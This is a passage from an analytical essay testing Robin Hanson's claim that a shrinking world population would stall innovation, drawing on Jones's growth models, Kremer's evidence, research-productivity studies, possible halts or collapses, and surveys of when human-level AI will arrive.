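The Malthusian model predicts higher wages whenever population falls, though, so they are not evidence of innovation. Bouscasse and colleagues also found no productivity growth in England before 1600. The Renaissance greatly changed art and learning, but Hanson's formula is about methods that raise output.

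The population also recovered after the plague. Hanson's formula gives a limit only if the decline continues. If an economy halves once and then grows at its old rate, innovation is delayed by at most one doubling time, and no invention is ruled out. The plague reduced the population through deaths, but the survivors were still willing to have large families. A decline caused by small families lacks this means of recovery. Hanson said on The Jim Rutt Show that the population of ancient Greece fell substantially after about 300 BC without any rise in fertility.

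### Whether slow progress is enough

Even if innovation only slows, the number of ideas still to come may be limited. In an interview with Stanford Graduate School of Business, Chad Jones imagines that each person has one idea a year. A constant population would then keep adding ideas forever, but ten billion people whose numbers halve every sixty years would only ever have about 870 billion more.

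Another reader of Hanson's post questioned whether the pace of innovation matters. If everything in the universe ran at half speed, progress would take twice as long by an outside clock, but nobody would lose anything. Similarly, when the population is smaller, fewer people live through each year of slow progress. This is a good argument against judging progress by the calendar, but it doesn't apply to inventions beyond the limit, because everyone born during the decline would live without them.

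The podcast's host, Jim Rutt, made a stronger case. If population fell from ten billion to two billion over about 150 years and then stayed there, innovation would run at a fifth of its old rate. Rutt concluded that any given advance would come only a few generations late. Hanson replied that nothing we know of would stop the decline at two billion.

Even if it did stop there, Rutt's conclusion would depend on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If innovation is proportional to population, the next 24 years' worth of innovation after the decline would take about 120 years, or four generations. If half of past growth came from output per person, it would take about 300 years. On Hanson's formula it would take about 550 years, and the 24 years' worth after that would take twice as long.

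## What growth theory predicts for a shrinking population

Hanson ties innovation to the size of the economy because the two have grown together in the past. Growth theory offers a reason for the link, and economists can use it to calculate what would happen to innovation and living standards if the population kept falling.

### Why ideas tie income to the number of people

Ideas, unlike most goods, are nonrival, which means that any number of people can use the same idea at once. Jones (2022) compares computers with software in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*. A million workers need a million computers, but a programmer has to write a spreadsheet program only once for all the workers to use it.

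Income per person depends on the number of machines per person, but on the total number of ideas. Doubling both a country's people and its machines leaves income per person unchanged, while doubling both the world's people and its ideas raises it, because everyone then has twice as many ideas to use. Since people find the ideas, a larger population should end up richer, other things being equal.

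This argument applies to the world as a whole, not to each country separately. Jones points out that nobody thinks Luxembourg grows only because of ideas from Luxembourg.

### The model

Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, asks what happens if population shrinks forever. Output in his model is

*Y* = *A*^*σ* × *N*,

where *Y* is output, *N* is the number of people, *A* is the stock of knowledge, and *σ* measures how strongly knowledge raises output. Dividing by *N* gives income per person, *y* = *A*^*σ*. Everyone both works and finds ideas, so the model has no separate group of researchers.

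The rest of the model is an idea production function, an equation for how fast knowledge grows. Jones uses two versions. In the first, the growth rate of knowledge is

*αN*,

where *α* is the amount each person adds to the growth rate. (It has nothing to do with the land share in the Malthusian formula, which economists also write as *α*.) A constant population would then produce constant percentage growth forever.

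Now let population fall at a rate *η*, so that after *t* years it is *N*₀ × e^(−*ηt*), where *N*₀ is today's population. Growth falls in proportion. If income per person grows at a rate *g* today, it grows at *g* × e^(−*ηt*) after *t* years. Adding up all future growth gives *g*/*η*, which is the total rise in the natural logarithm of income. Income therefore approaches a ceiling of

*y*\* = *y*₀ × exp(*g*/*η*),

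where *y*₀ is income per person today.

In the second version, the growth rate of knowledge is

*αN*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*).

The exponent *λ* accounts for duplicated work. If *λ* is below one, doubling the number of people less than doubles the rate of discovery, because some of them make the same discoveries. The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When *β* is 3 and *λ* is 1, each 1% increase in knowledge raises the number of people needed for the next 1% by about 3%.

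To find the ceiling here, we multiply both sides by *A*^*β* and add up over time. That gives

(*A*/*A*₀)^*β* = 1 + (*βg*_A/(*λη*)) × (1 − e^(−*ληt*)),

where *A*₀ is today's stock of knowledge and *g*_A is its growth rate today. As *t* increases, the last bracket approaches one. Income is *A*^*σ*, so its growth rate *g* equals *σg*_A, and raising both sides to the power *σ*/*β* gives

*y*\* = *y*₀ × (1 + *g*/(*γη*))^(*γ*/*λ*), with *γ* = *λσ*/*β*.

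The symbol *γ* combines the other three into one measure of how much a larger population raises income in the long run. If population grew steadily at rate *n*, income per person would eventually grow at *γn*.

### How high the ceiling is

Jones sets *σ* to 1 and takes the other exponents from estimates of American research productivity, which fit either *β* = 3 with *λ* = 1 or *β* = 2 with *λ* = ¾. If income grows by 1% a year at first and population falls by 1% a year, the first version gives a ceiling of e, or about 2.7, times today's income. The second version gives a ceiling of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6, times today's income with *β* = 3 and *λ* = 1, and about 1.9 times with *β* = 2 and *λ* = ¾.

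The ceiling is more sensitive to the rate of decline in the first version than in the second. The table gives income at the ceiling as a multiple of today's income.

| Population falls each year by | Halving time | First version | Second version, *β* = 3, *λ* = 1 | Second version, *β* = 2, *λ* = ¾ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 139 years | 7.4 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 1% | 69 years | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
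| 2% | 35 years | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

Jones also reports that knowledge takes 85 to 133 years to rise halfway to its ceiling in the second version and about 250 years in the first. He presents these half-lives alongside the 1% case, but they match his formulas only if population falls by 0.5% a year. At 1%, the formulas give 49 to 73 years for the second version and 97 years for the first.

He starts from growth of 1% because that is roughly how fast productivity has grown. American income per person has grown at about 2%, but part of that came from sources that can't last, such as rising education.

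### How growth fades

The next table shows the second version over time, with *β* = 3 and *λ* = 1, for a population that falls by 1% a year and for one that stays constant. Income starts at 1.

| Years from the start | Growth, shrinking population | Growth, constant population | Income, shrinking population | Income, constant population |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00% | 1.00% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
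| 30 | 0.42% | 0.53% | 1.21 | 1.24 |
| 70 | 0.20% | 0.32% | 1.36 | 1.46 |
| 200 | 0.04% | 0.14% | 1.53 | 1.91 |
| 500 | 0.002% | 0.06% | 1.58 | 2.52 |

After seventy years of population decline, growth is down to 0.20% a year. It would have fallen to 0.32% even with a constant population, so most of the slowdown comes from ideas getting harder to find, which a growing number of researchers made up for in the past. Over these seventy years, growth slows more because the number of researchers stops rising than because it shrinks, so a policy that merely stabilised the population would prevent only a small part of the slowdown.

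The difference becomes important later, because income never doubles with a shrinking population. With a constant population, it doubles after about 230 years and keeps rising, though the next doubling takes nearly 1,900 more years.

Hanson's formula is a special case of Jones's second version, with *λ* = 1 and the size of the economy in place of population. Hanson assumes that each year's worth of innovation takes about 2.9% more effort than the last, because that is how fast the economy used to grow. With *β* = 3 and initial growth of 1%, Jones's figure is 3%. If population and the economy both shrink by 1% a year, the two therefore give almost the same answer, with Jones's second version allowing 46 years' worth of innovation after the peak and Hanson's formula allowing 47. Jones's first version, in which ideas don't get harder to find, corresponds to the rule in Hanson's earlier post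 and allows 100 years' worth.

This agreement gives Hanson some support, because Jones's value of *β* comes from data on research while Hanson infers his from economic growth. But it can't support their shared assumption that fewer people find fewer ideas.

Innovation fades gradually in Jones's model, as it does in Hanson's. In an interview with Gilson (2022), in *Baby Bust*, Jones said that the slowdown would probably take many decades, and that living standards in his model stagnate but never fall. That result depends on people keeping all their knowledge. Jones acknowledges in the paper that if knowledge decayed at a constant rate, living standards would eventually decline.

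### More land and machinery for each person

A shrinking population leaves more land and machinery per person, but Jones argues that the extra machinery wouldn't make up for the missing ideas for long. Machinery wears out at 3% to 5% a year or more, while population is unlikely to shrink by much more than 1% a year, so the surplus machines would wear out faster than the workforce shrank.

Land doesn't wear out, so a shrinking population has more of it per person. In the Malthusian formula from the first section, a land share of one tenth and a population falling by 1% a year would add a tenth of a percentage point to annual income growth. That is little compared with today's growth, but more than ideas would contribute after 200 years. Jones leaves land out of his model, citing work by the economist Sasaki in which extra capital per worker stops raising output in the long run unless it can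 easily replace labour. The same should hold for land, since one person could not do much with a continent. More land per person might raise the ceiling somewhat, but is unlikely to remove it.

### Whether a late recovery in births would help

Jones also models families who choose how many children to have. These parents don't consider that their children may find ideas that benefit everyone, so they have fewer children than would be best for their descendants. A government could correct this by subsidizing births. If it acts early enough, population and income per person grow without limit, eventually at 1.16% and 0.43% a year.

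But the subsidy can come too late. As population falls and knowledge accumulates, the ideas one more person would contribute become worth less relative to existing knowledge. In Jones's calibration, once productivity growth drops below about 0.1% a year, even the best policy leads to a shrinking population and stagnant incomes. By his equations, an economy that started with 1% growth and lost 0.5% of its people each year would take about 240 years to reach that point.

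This result is less certain than the ceiling itself. It depends on how much weight a policy should give to people who might never exist, and economists disagree about that. It also assumes that everyone has the same preferences, which leaves out groups with large families. Jones acknowledges that such groups might eventually reverse the decline.

### The long-run evidence

Not all growth models have this ceiling. In one family of models from the late 1990s, a larger population makes more kinds of product, and how fast each product improves depends on how many researchers work on it. By the same logic, a shrinking population could drop some products and keep as many researchers on each of the rest, and incomes would keep rising. Jones objects that research has also become harder within individual products and industries, contrary to what these models assume.

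Kremer (1993) tests the link between population and ideas in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. He assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, so technology grows at a rate proportional to population. He adds the Malthusian assumption that technology limits how many people can live. Together, these assumptions imply that a larger population should grow faster.

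World population followed this pattern for most of history. It grew by less than 0.001% a year before 10,000 BC, 0.037% a year from then until the year 1, 0.073% a year from then until 1600, and about 2% a year in the 1960s. The pattern holds in four sets of population estimates and breaks down only in recent decades, when rising incomes began to lower birth rates.

Kremer has no separate measure of technology over time, which weakens this test. He infers technology from population, so anything else that made technology accelerate would produce the same pattern. He accepts that other explanations may be possible, but sees no reason to prefer them to a simple theory that fits. His data also provide little evidence about decline, because world population falls in only one of his 37 periods, the century of the Black Death.

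Kremer's second test avoids the first problem. When the last ice age ended, rising seas separated several populations that had similar technology. If population drives invention, the larger regions should have advanced further by about 1500, when European voyages ended the separation.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People around 1500 | People per km² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 |
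| The Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 |

The regions rank as predicted. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars. Australia's hunter-gatherers had boomerangs and polished stone tools, and Tasmania's had neither. On nearby Flinders Island, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculates that the probability of the four inhabited regions falling into this order by chance is 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

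Five regions are still a very small sample, and they differed in climate, crops and animals as well as in size. Population density, Kremer's other measure of technology, doesn't clearly separate Tasmania from Australia. He attributes this to the desert that covers more than half of Australia.

Tasmania also seems to have lost technology. Its people once made bone tools and later stopped. Discover's *100,000 Years of Dramatic Population Changes* describes a model by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who concluded that the island's population had at some point become too small to pass on complex skills. About 4,000 people lived there in the eighteenth century. A world of ten billion that halved every sixty years would take nearly 1,300 years to shrink to that number, and would have written records. Tasmania is therefore good evidence that very small, isolated groups can lose skills, but we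 can infer little from it about a world that still has a billion people. Kremer thinks such losses matter little for the world as a whole.

### Where the innovations come from

Innovation is far more geographically concentrated than population, so the number of people can't be all that matters. In *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run*, Buera, Kornejew and colleagues (2026) used language models to pick out 54,079 innovations from Wikipedia, from prehistory to 1999, and to record where and when each one first worked. They found that over the last three centuries, one or two countries at a time made half of the world's innovations, with less than a tenth of its people.

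By that measure, a person in a leading country was at least nine times as likely to produce an innovation as a person elsewhere. That difference is about as large as the effect of halving the population three times, which would take 180 years on Hanson's central figures. The number of innovations per person can also change greatly within one country. Britain's rose to a very high level during the Industrial Revolution and then stagnated, while America's rose for two centuries.

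English Wikipedia might exaggerate the role of English-speaking countries. Buera and colleagues checked this against patent records from 1970 to 1999 and found no strong bias, but that check can't rule out bias in earlier centuries. They also weight every innovation equally, and their count ends before most of the recent growth in Chinese research.

These findings don't refute Jones or Kremer. Buera and colleagues report that a country's population explains little of its innovation *per person*, which is what Kremer's assumption implies. If everyone has the same chance of inventing something, a country with twice the people should have twice the innovations and the same number per person. In their model, a country's innovation rises in proportion to its population when other conditions stay the same. They also find that innovations in the leading country predict growth elsewhere, more strongly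 in the twentieth century than before, as we would expect if ideas spread.

The concentration does make world population a poor guide to how much innovation there will be. Innovation depends more on how many people live in the places that innovate and how productive those places are. The outlook could be worse than Hanson expects, since most of the rich countries that lead in research already have fertility below replacement. It could also be better, because if people in the rest of the world became even a third as inventive as people in the leading countries, total innovation would roughly double, enough to offset one halving of the population.

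Such a change may be hard to bring about. Buera and colleagues find that mathematics and literature are also far more geographically concentrated than population, which they take to suggest that creative people gain a lot from working near each other. Wider education may not be enough to reproduce those gains in many more places.

### Better-educated researchers

Past American growth shows how much growth can come from sources other than population. Jones roughly estimates how much each source contributed to the 2% annual growth in US income per person since the 1950s.

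| Source | Percentage points a year |
| --- | --- |
| More of the population in research | 0.7 |
| More education | 0.5 |
| Better use of talent and other resources | 0.3 |
| Population growth | 0.3 |
| More of the population in work | 0.2 |

Population growth is the only source of growth that could continue forever, because the others have natural limits. The share of people who work or do research cannot exceed 100%, and lifespan limits years of schooling. The question is how long these other sources could delay the effects of a shrinking population.

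More education probably can't offset a shrinking population for long. A year of schooling raises a worker's output by about 5% to 7%. If the same is true of research, four extra years for everyone would raise each researcher's output by 22% to 31%. A population falling by 1% a year would cancel that gain in 20 to 27 years. Average schooling in the United States has also levelled off since the 1990s, after rising by almost a year per decade for most of the 20th century.

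Better-educated people could permanently make up for falling numbers only if each generation learned more from the same number of years of schooling, in proportion to what its parents knew. A child whose parents knew twice as much would have to learn twice as much in an hour of class. Jones finds essentially no evidence of this. He told Gilson that it is hard to imagine one highly educated person replacing a billion people who include an Einstein.

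### More researchers

The number of researchers has much more room to grow. By the usual count, the world has fewer than ten million, or one or two for every thousand people. Jones thinks the number could rise three- to sevenfold as China, India and other countries develop. Women are another large source of talent, since they made up less than 12% of American inventors in 2016.

We can include this in the second version of his model, with *β* = 3 and *λ* = 1, by letting the share of people in research rise steadily for a century and then stay constant, while population falls by 1% a year throughout. If the share triples, the remaining progress rises from 46 to 67 years' worth, and the ceiling on income rises from 1.6 to just under 2 times today's level. If the share rises sevenfold, the remaining progress is 87 years' worth and the ceiling is 2.4 times today's level. Such an increase could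 add twenty to forty years' worth of innovation to Hanson's estimate, which is large compared with the uncertainty about halving times.

Keeping growth at 1% would be harder. The number of researchers would have to grow by 3% a year, and their share of the shrinking population by 4%. The number of researchers has grown at about that rate in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, rising by 4.1% a year between 1981 and 2003 and by 2.8% a year from then until 2018. But if researchers started at 1.5 per thousand people, they would make up a tenth of the population, including children and pensioners, after about 105 years. On these assumptions, steady growth might be possible for several decades but not for centuries.

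These figures are optimistic for two reasons. First, the people who are best at research are likely to enter it first, so later recruits would probably add less. In its column on Jones's work, which SIEPR republished, *The Economist* also expects each additional researcher to be less productive. Second, researchers would duplicate some of each other's work, which would reduce the gain further. If *λ* is ¾, three times as many researchers produce only 2.3 times as much progress at any given level of knowledge.

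The other difficulty is that much innovation may not come from professional researchers. Official counts mostly leave out the work of starting new firms and record little research outside manufacturing. In Jones's simple model, everyone finds ideas while doing ordinary work. If that is close to the truth, moving people from ordinary jobs into laboratories would add less than these calculations suggest, because we would lose the ideas they would have had in their old jobs.

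## Other ways scientific progress could slow or stop

Hanson and Jones expect progress to slow because there will be fewer people. It could also slow if each researcher achieves less, useful ideas run out, governments block research, or a disaster destroys the means of doing it. Any of these could shorten Hanson's seventy years, and some could pause progress even if the population never fell.

### How economists measure research productivity

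Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured research productivity as a growth rate divided by the number of researchers behind it. They looked at growth in crop yields, in the power of computer chips, and in the output that the whole economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. To estimate the number of researchers, they divided spending on research and development (R&D) by the average earnings of male university graduates. This counts spending on laboratories and equipment as the number of graduates the same money could have hired. It also gives less weight to less talented researchers, because they earn less.

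Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity has fallen steeply almost everywhere.

| Field | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Corn, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold |
| Corn, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | 5-fold | 12-fold |
| New drugs approved in the US | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold |
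| Whole US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold |

From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or grew about 35% a year. Keeping up that pace took 18 times as much research at the end of the period as at the start, so research productivity fell by 6.8% a year. The estimate depends on which firms' spending counts as chip research, but productivity fell eightfold even on the most conservative measure. For corn, research productivity fell by a larger factor than research effort rose, because yield growth more than halved.

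In the 2020 version of their paper, Bloom and colleagues say that ideas are getting harder to find "everywhere we look". That is a slight exaggeration, because by their own figures cotton research became more productive if we include crop protection. The productivity of drug research also recovered somewhat after 2007, by which time it had fallen 11-fold. But the general pattern is strong, and the blog Nintil cites a 2020 follow-up that used the same method and found a similar decline outside the United States.

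Part of the decline comes from Bloom and colleagues defining an idea as an improvement of a given percentage. If corn yields rise by two bushels an acre every year, farmers gain as much each year as before, but the percentage growth falls. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that a more accurate title for their paper might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. But the definition doesn't explain the whole decline. For medical research, they counted years of life saved instead of percentages, because life expectancy rises by a fairly steady number of years each decade. The years saved per publication on heart disease still fell about fivefold.

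Hanson's formula already allows for research productivity to fall by 2.9% a year, so a fall doesn't automatically shorten his seventy years. If we replace that rate with 5.1%, the rate at which it fell in the US economy, progress after the peak drops from 43 to 33 years' worth in his central case.

### Whether ideas or growth are getting harder to find

Bloom and colleagues infer the number of ideas from growth, so anything else that holds growth back looks like a shortage of ideas. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren’t Getting Harder to Find* gives the example of better seeds that farmers don't buy, perhaps because they haven't heard of them or think them risky. Yields would stagnate even though researchers were as productive as ever.

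*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) separates the two steps by using patents to count ideas. It matches patents to US Census records of private firms with employees, from 1977 to 2021. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D rose by about half. In the late 1970s, a firm that increased its R&D by 10% went on to get about 2.6% more patents. By 2016, the same increase was followed by about 4.8% more.

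Earlier studies that found a decline mostly used firms listed on the stock market, and Fort and colleagues also find that patents per dollar fell among these firms. But listed firms' share of patents has dropped from 63% to 55%, so such studies leave out a growing share of invention. Fort and colleagues adjust R&D spending for consumer prices, while Bloom and colleagues adjust it for graduate earnings. This difference doesn't explain the disagreement, because earnings usually rise faster than prices, so adjusting for earnings would make patents per unit of research rise even more.

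Patent quality could still have fallen as the number of patents rose. To check this, Fort and colleagues looked at breakthrough patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Breakthroughs per dollar rose sharply, fell back, and ended above where they started. They also found that the link between firms' growth in patents and their growth in sales per worker didn't weaken. Patents accounted for 1 to 4 percentage points of sales growth in every five-year period. Factors other than patents and employment added 4 to 19 points in each period from 1982 to 2007, then subtracted a little over the next decade.

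Much of the disagreement is about what counts as an idea. Fort and colleagues link a firm's growth to the *percentage* growth of its stock of patents, so a firm with 1,000 patents must add ten times as many as a firm with 100 to get the same predicted growth. Steady growth therefore requires more patents each year, and patents per dollar haven't risen nearly fast enough to provide them without more research. The total stock of US patents has grown faster over the period, but R&D spending also roughly tripled. Both teams agree that the economy now gets less growth from each unit of research, which is what matters for Hanson's argument.

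They disagree about the cause, and so about whether governments can do anything about it. Asterisk attributes it to markets, citing research showing that the most productive firms no longer gain market share as they used to and that lagging firms are slower to catch up. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025) suggests another possibility, finding that returns to R&D in American manufacturing rose sharply between 1976 and 2018, but that innovations also became obsolete faster. If a firm's new product mainly replaces a rival's, the firm can gain a lot while the economy gains little.

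Better competition policy might therefore recover some of the lost growth, but the gain would probably come only once, raising Hanson's limit without removing it. There is also no agreed measure to settle the dispute. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) counts at least five ways to measure research productivity, and they don't rise and fall together.

### Whether research has become less disruptive

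Another claim is that researchers increasingly extend existing work instead of replacing it. The evidence comes from the CD index, which uses citations to judge whether a paper or patent made earlier work less relevant. Take all the later works that cite either a paper or something in its reference list. Let *A* be the number that cite the paper but none of its references, *B* the number that cite both, and *C* the number that cite only the references. The score is

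(*A* − *B*)/(*A* + *B* + *C*).

It runs from −1 to 1. If *A* is 30, *B* is 10 and *C* is 60, the score is 0.2. A high score means that later authors cite the paper without the work it built on, as though it had replaced that work. Researchers often count only the citations from the first five years.

Funk and Owen-Smith found in 2017 that disruptiveness scores had declined across 2.9 million US patents from 1977 to 2005, according to *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory of such studies. In 2023, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that scores had also declined for scientific papers.

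Missing data can seriously distort the index. If a database has no reference list for a paper, *B* and *C* are both zero, so the paper gets the highest possible score as soon as anyone cites it. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) checked random samples of 100 papers and 100 patents with this top score and no recorded references, and found that 93% of the papers and 98% of the patents actually did cite earlier work. Leaving such records out removed the decline for papers and reduced it for patents.

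*Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) replies that a decline remains after a statistical adjustment for works with no recorded references. But the adjusted decline is small, at least in the early decades. Papers from 1969 scored about 0.013 lower than papers from the start of the series in the 1940s, while having no recorded references raised a paper's score by 0.69. Missing references in one paper in fifty would therefore change the average score by as much as the whole decline up to 1969.

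There has probably been some decline, at least for patents, but it is weak evidence about whether innovation will pause. The index measures how authors cite each other, and citation habits change. For example, longer reference lists tend to lower the score because they give later authors more older works to cite. Also, an invention that improves on existing methods can raise output as much as one that replaces them.

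### The burden of knowledge

As knowledge accumulates, newcomers have more to learn before they can contribute anything new, a problem economists call the burden of knowledge. Kenny (2023), in *The Ultimate Resource is Peaking*, contrasts the stirrup, whose inventor needed to understand horses, leather and ironwork, with the Covid-19 vaccine, which took doctoral-level knowledge of RNA and much else. Ben Jones showed in 2009 that inventors were getting their first patent at a later age and working in larger teams.

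Longer training slows research much less than falling research productivity does. Suppose that researchers finish training at 30 and retire at 65, and that training gets a year longer every decade. After 70 years, a research career would last 28 years instead of 35, a loss of a fifth. Bloom and colleagues' figure for the US economy implies that research productivity falls by that much in less than five years.

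Researchers can avoid some of the extra training by specializing, but then they need more collaborators. If a project that once took three people now takes six, output per researcher halves, even before counting the time they spend coordinating. Larger teams may therefore explain more of the decline than extra training does. New knowledge can also reduce how much researchers have to learn, because a simpler theory may replace several old ones, and medical students, for example, no longer need to learn how to balance the four humours.

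The burden of knowledge is one explanation for falling research productivity, so we shouldn't count it as a separate loss. Researchers are ageing partly because of low fertility, since smaller young generations raise the average age. Kenny adds that people increasingly want better services, where productivity is hard to raise, and that this slows progress regardless of how hard research is. He expects progress to slow considerably but not to stop as long as there are people.

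### Whether the discoverable ideas are running out

More research still helps when ideas are harder to find, but it would achieve nothing if there were none left. The economist Robert Gordon comes closest to predicting this. *Draft for comment*, an essay on stagnation, quotes his phrase "the death of innovation, the end of growth" and contrasts him with Tyler Cowen, who thinks America has used up its easy gains but will eventually find more.

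Individual technologies reach limits. An engine can't do more work than the energy in its fuel allows, and an ordinary transistor can't be smaller than an atom. Economies have kept growing by moving to new fields, for example from steam to electricity and then to semiconductors. Bloom and colleagues considered whether new fields might make up for declining returns within old ones. Their figures for the whole US economy include all the new fields, and research productivity still fell 41-fold, so new fields have kept growth going only with much more research.

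The best reply to the exhaustion claim is that people also get better at finding ideas. *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”* argues that growth depends on the balance between this improvement and the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, and that the improvement has usually been greater, since growth has accelerated over the long run. New instruments can also make possible easy discoveries that nobody could have made before. After the invention of the microscope, a patient observer could find new forms of life in a drop of pond water.

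This reply is weaker for a shrinking world because it relies partly on a growing total of people and money to make us better at finding ideas, and Hanson argues that this total will fall. The long acceleration also happened while population was rising, so it can't show that better methods alone would have been enough. But the reply still shows that harder discoveries are not evidence that discoveries are about to end. Chip density grew at about the same rate for over forty years while research productivity fell 18-fold.

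We also know that human-level intelligence is physically possible, because brains have it. Whether people could build it at a reasonable cost is a separate question.

### Deliberate halts

Governments and public opinion have slowed or stopped some technologies. In 1973, the US Atomic Energy Commission projected that nuclear power would supply more than half of American electricity by 2000. Its share has been about a fifth since the late 1980s, partly because stricter regulation made new plants too expensive. Opposition from scientists and activists has prevented most experiments on cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. China imprisoned a scientist who had edited the genes of human embryos.

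A few strict countries can hold back a technology worldwide, because most research in any field happens in a small number of places. Secret work is harder to prevent. The Soviet Union, for example, kept developing biological weapons after signing a treaty that banned them.

None of these halts stopped innovation in general. The American economy kept growing without the nuclear plants, as researchers and investors worked on other things. The longest halt has lasted about fifty years so far, so these cases don't show whether one could last for centuries.

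A halt to AI research would matter more to Hanson's argument than a halt to nuclear power, because human-level AI could prevent the pause in innovation. But the length of the halt is crucial. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026. That September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, called for the industry to coordinate how fast it advances. Both a two-week pause and a slower pace are very different from a halt that lasts for generations.

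Hanson's central case illustrates the difference. Suppose human-level AI is fifty years of innovation away, and that a halt delays it by as long as the halt lasts.

| Length of halt | Innovation needed (years' worth) | Arrival of human-level AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 50 | year 63 |
| two weeks | 50.04 | about five weeks later |
| ten years | 60 | year 100 |
| twenty years | 70 | year 208 |
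| twenty-five years | 75 | never |

As before, "never" means not until the economy grows again. A two-week halt causes a five-week delay because the economy has to make up the lost progress later, when innovation is slower. The table overstates the effect of long halts, since better chips and mathematics from other fields would still help AI when research resumed. If human-level AI is only a decade or two away, even a thirty-year halt would leave time for it.

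A halt of that length would be hard to maintain. A country or company that broke the agreement would gain far more from human-level AI than from a new reactor design, and AI software is easy to copy. But only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so governments could control the supply. Each new generation would also have to agree to continue the halt, and people in a poorer, shrinking society might want AI more than their grandparents did.

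### War and collapse

Even very large wars have not stopped innovation for long. Asterisk points out that American income per person has grown at about 2% a year over the long run, through two world wars and the Great Depression. This is weak evidence about worse disasters, since neither world war destroyed America's factories or universities. After the fall of Rome, incomes in western Europe took many centuries to recover.

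Low fertility makes disasters more dangerous, because recovery depends on whether the survivors have large families, as they did after the Black Death. If a war halved the world economy at its peak, and the economy then kept halving every sixty years, Hanson's formula would give only 28 years' worth of innovation after the peak, compared with 43 without the war.

Such a disaster might reduce innovation by a larger fraction than it reduces the population. Research is concentrated in a few countries, which could be among the main targets in a nuclear war. Advanced chips also depend on suppliers in many countries, so losing one important supplier could stop production everywhere for years. But survivors would still have books, working machines and proof that the lost technologies were possible, so rebuilding should be easier than inventing them the first time.

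Published probabilities for such outcomes are mostly personal judgements. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimates a chance of about one in thirty that an engineered pandemic will destroy humanity's long-term potential within a century. In 2023, the essayist Scott Alexander wrote in *Pause for Thought* that if AI never arrives, humanity has a greater than 50% chance of being dead or in steep decline within a hundred years. His main reason was synthetic biology, followed by a combination of stagnation, authoritarian government and falling fertility. He didn't calculate this figure from a model, and because it combines extinction with decline, it isn't a probability of stagnation alone.

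### Which causes could stop progress within seventy years

War or some other collapse is the most plausible way for progress to stop outright. It is unlikely in any given decade, but it could end research in many fields and countries at once, and a shrinking population might not rebuild.

A lasting international halt to AI is the next most serious threat. Most other innovation would continue, but a halt of several decades could delay human-level AI until a shrinking economy could no longer develop it. Brain emulation would remain possible unless the same rules covered it. A worldwide ban on innovation in general is much less plausible, because every country would have an incentive to break it.

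Falling research productivity, including the burden of knowledge, ranks third. It is by far the most likely of these causes to continue, but on its own it slows progress without stopping it, as in Jones's model with a constant population.

Running out of ideas comes last. It would be the hardest to reverse, but there is no sign that it will happen on that timescale.

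## When human-level AI is expected

Hanson's central estimate is that the world has about seventy years' worth of innovation left, so his argument depends heavily on whether human-level AI needs more than that. Forecasters usually give a calendar date instead, but most assume that research continues as normal, so their dates are easy to convert into years' worth of innovation. AI Impacts, a project that surveys AI researchers, notes in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) that its estimates all suppose that science continues "without major negative disruption". A forecast of 2050 therefore means about 24 years' worth of innovation from now, even if a shrinking economy would take longer to achieve it. Seventy years' worth corresponds to about 2095, so we can compare forecasts by the probability they give to human-level AI arriving by that year.

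### What AI researchers expect

Since 2016, AI Impacts has asked people who publish at leading AI conferences and journals when "high-level machine intelligence" will exist. AI Impacts defines this as AI that, without help, can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some respondents give the years by which they think the probability will reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Others give a probability for each of several listed years. AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's answers and averages the curves. Its headline date is the year when the average reaches 50%. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement.

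*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports the latest results. AI Impacts also asks separately when machines could do every occupation, and the table includes those answers.

| Round | Respondents | Even chance of AI that can do every task | Years away | Even chance of AI that can do every occupation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2116 (median answer) |
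| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

AI Impacts published the 2024 round only in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, so the answers are nearly two years old. About 10% of the people it invited replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences that AI Impacts samples from. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys like this may overrepresent people who are optimistic about their own field.

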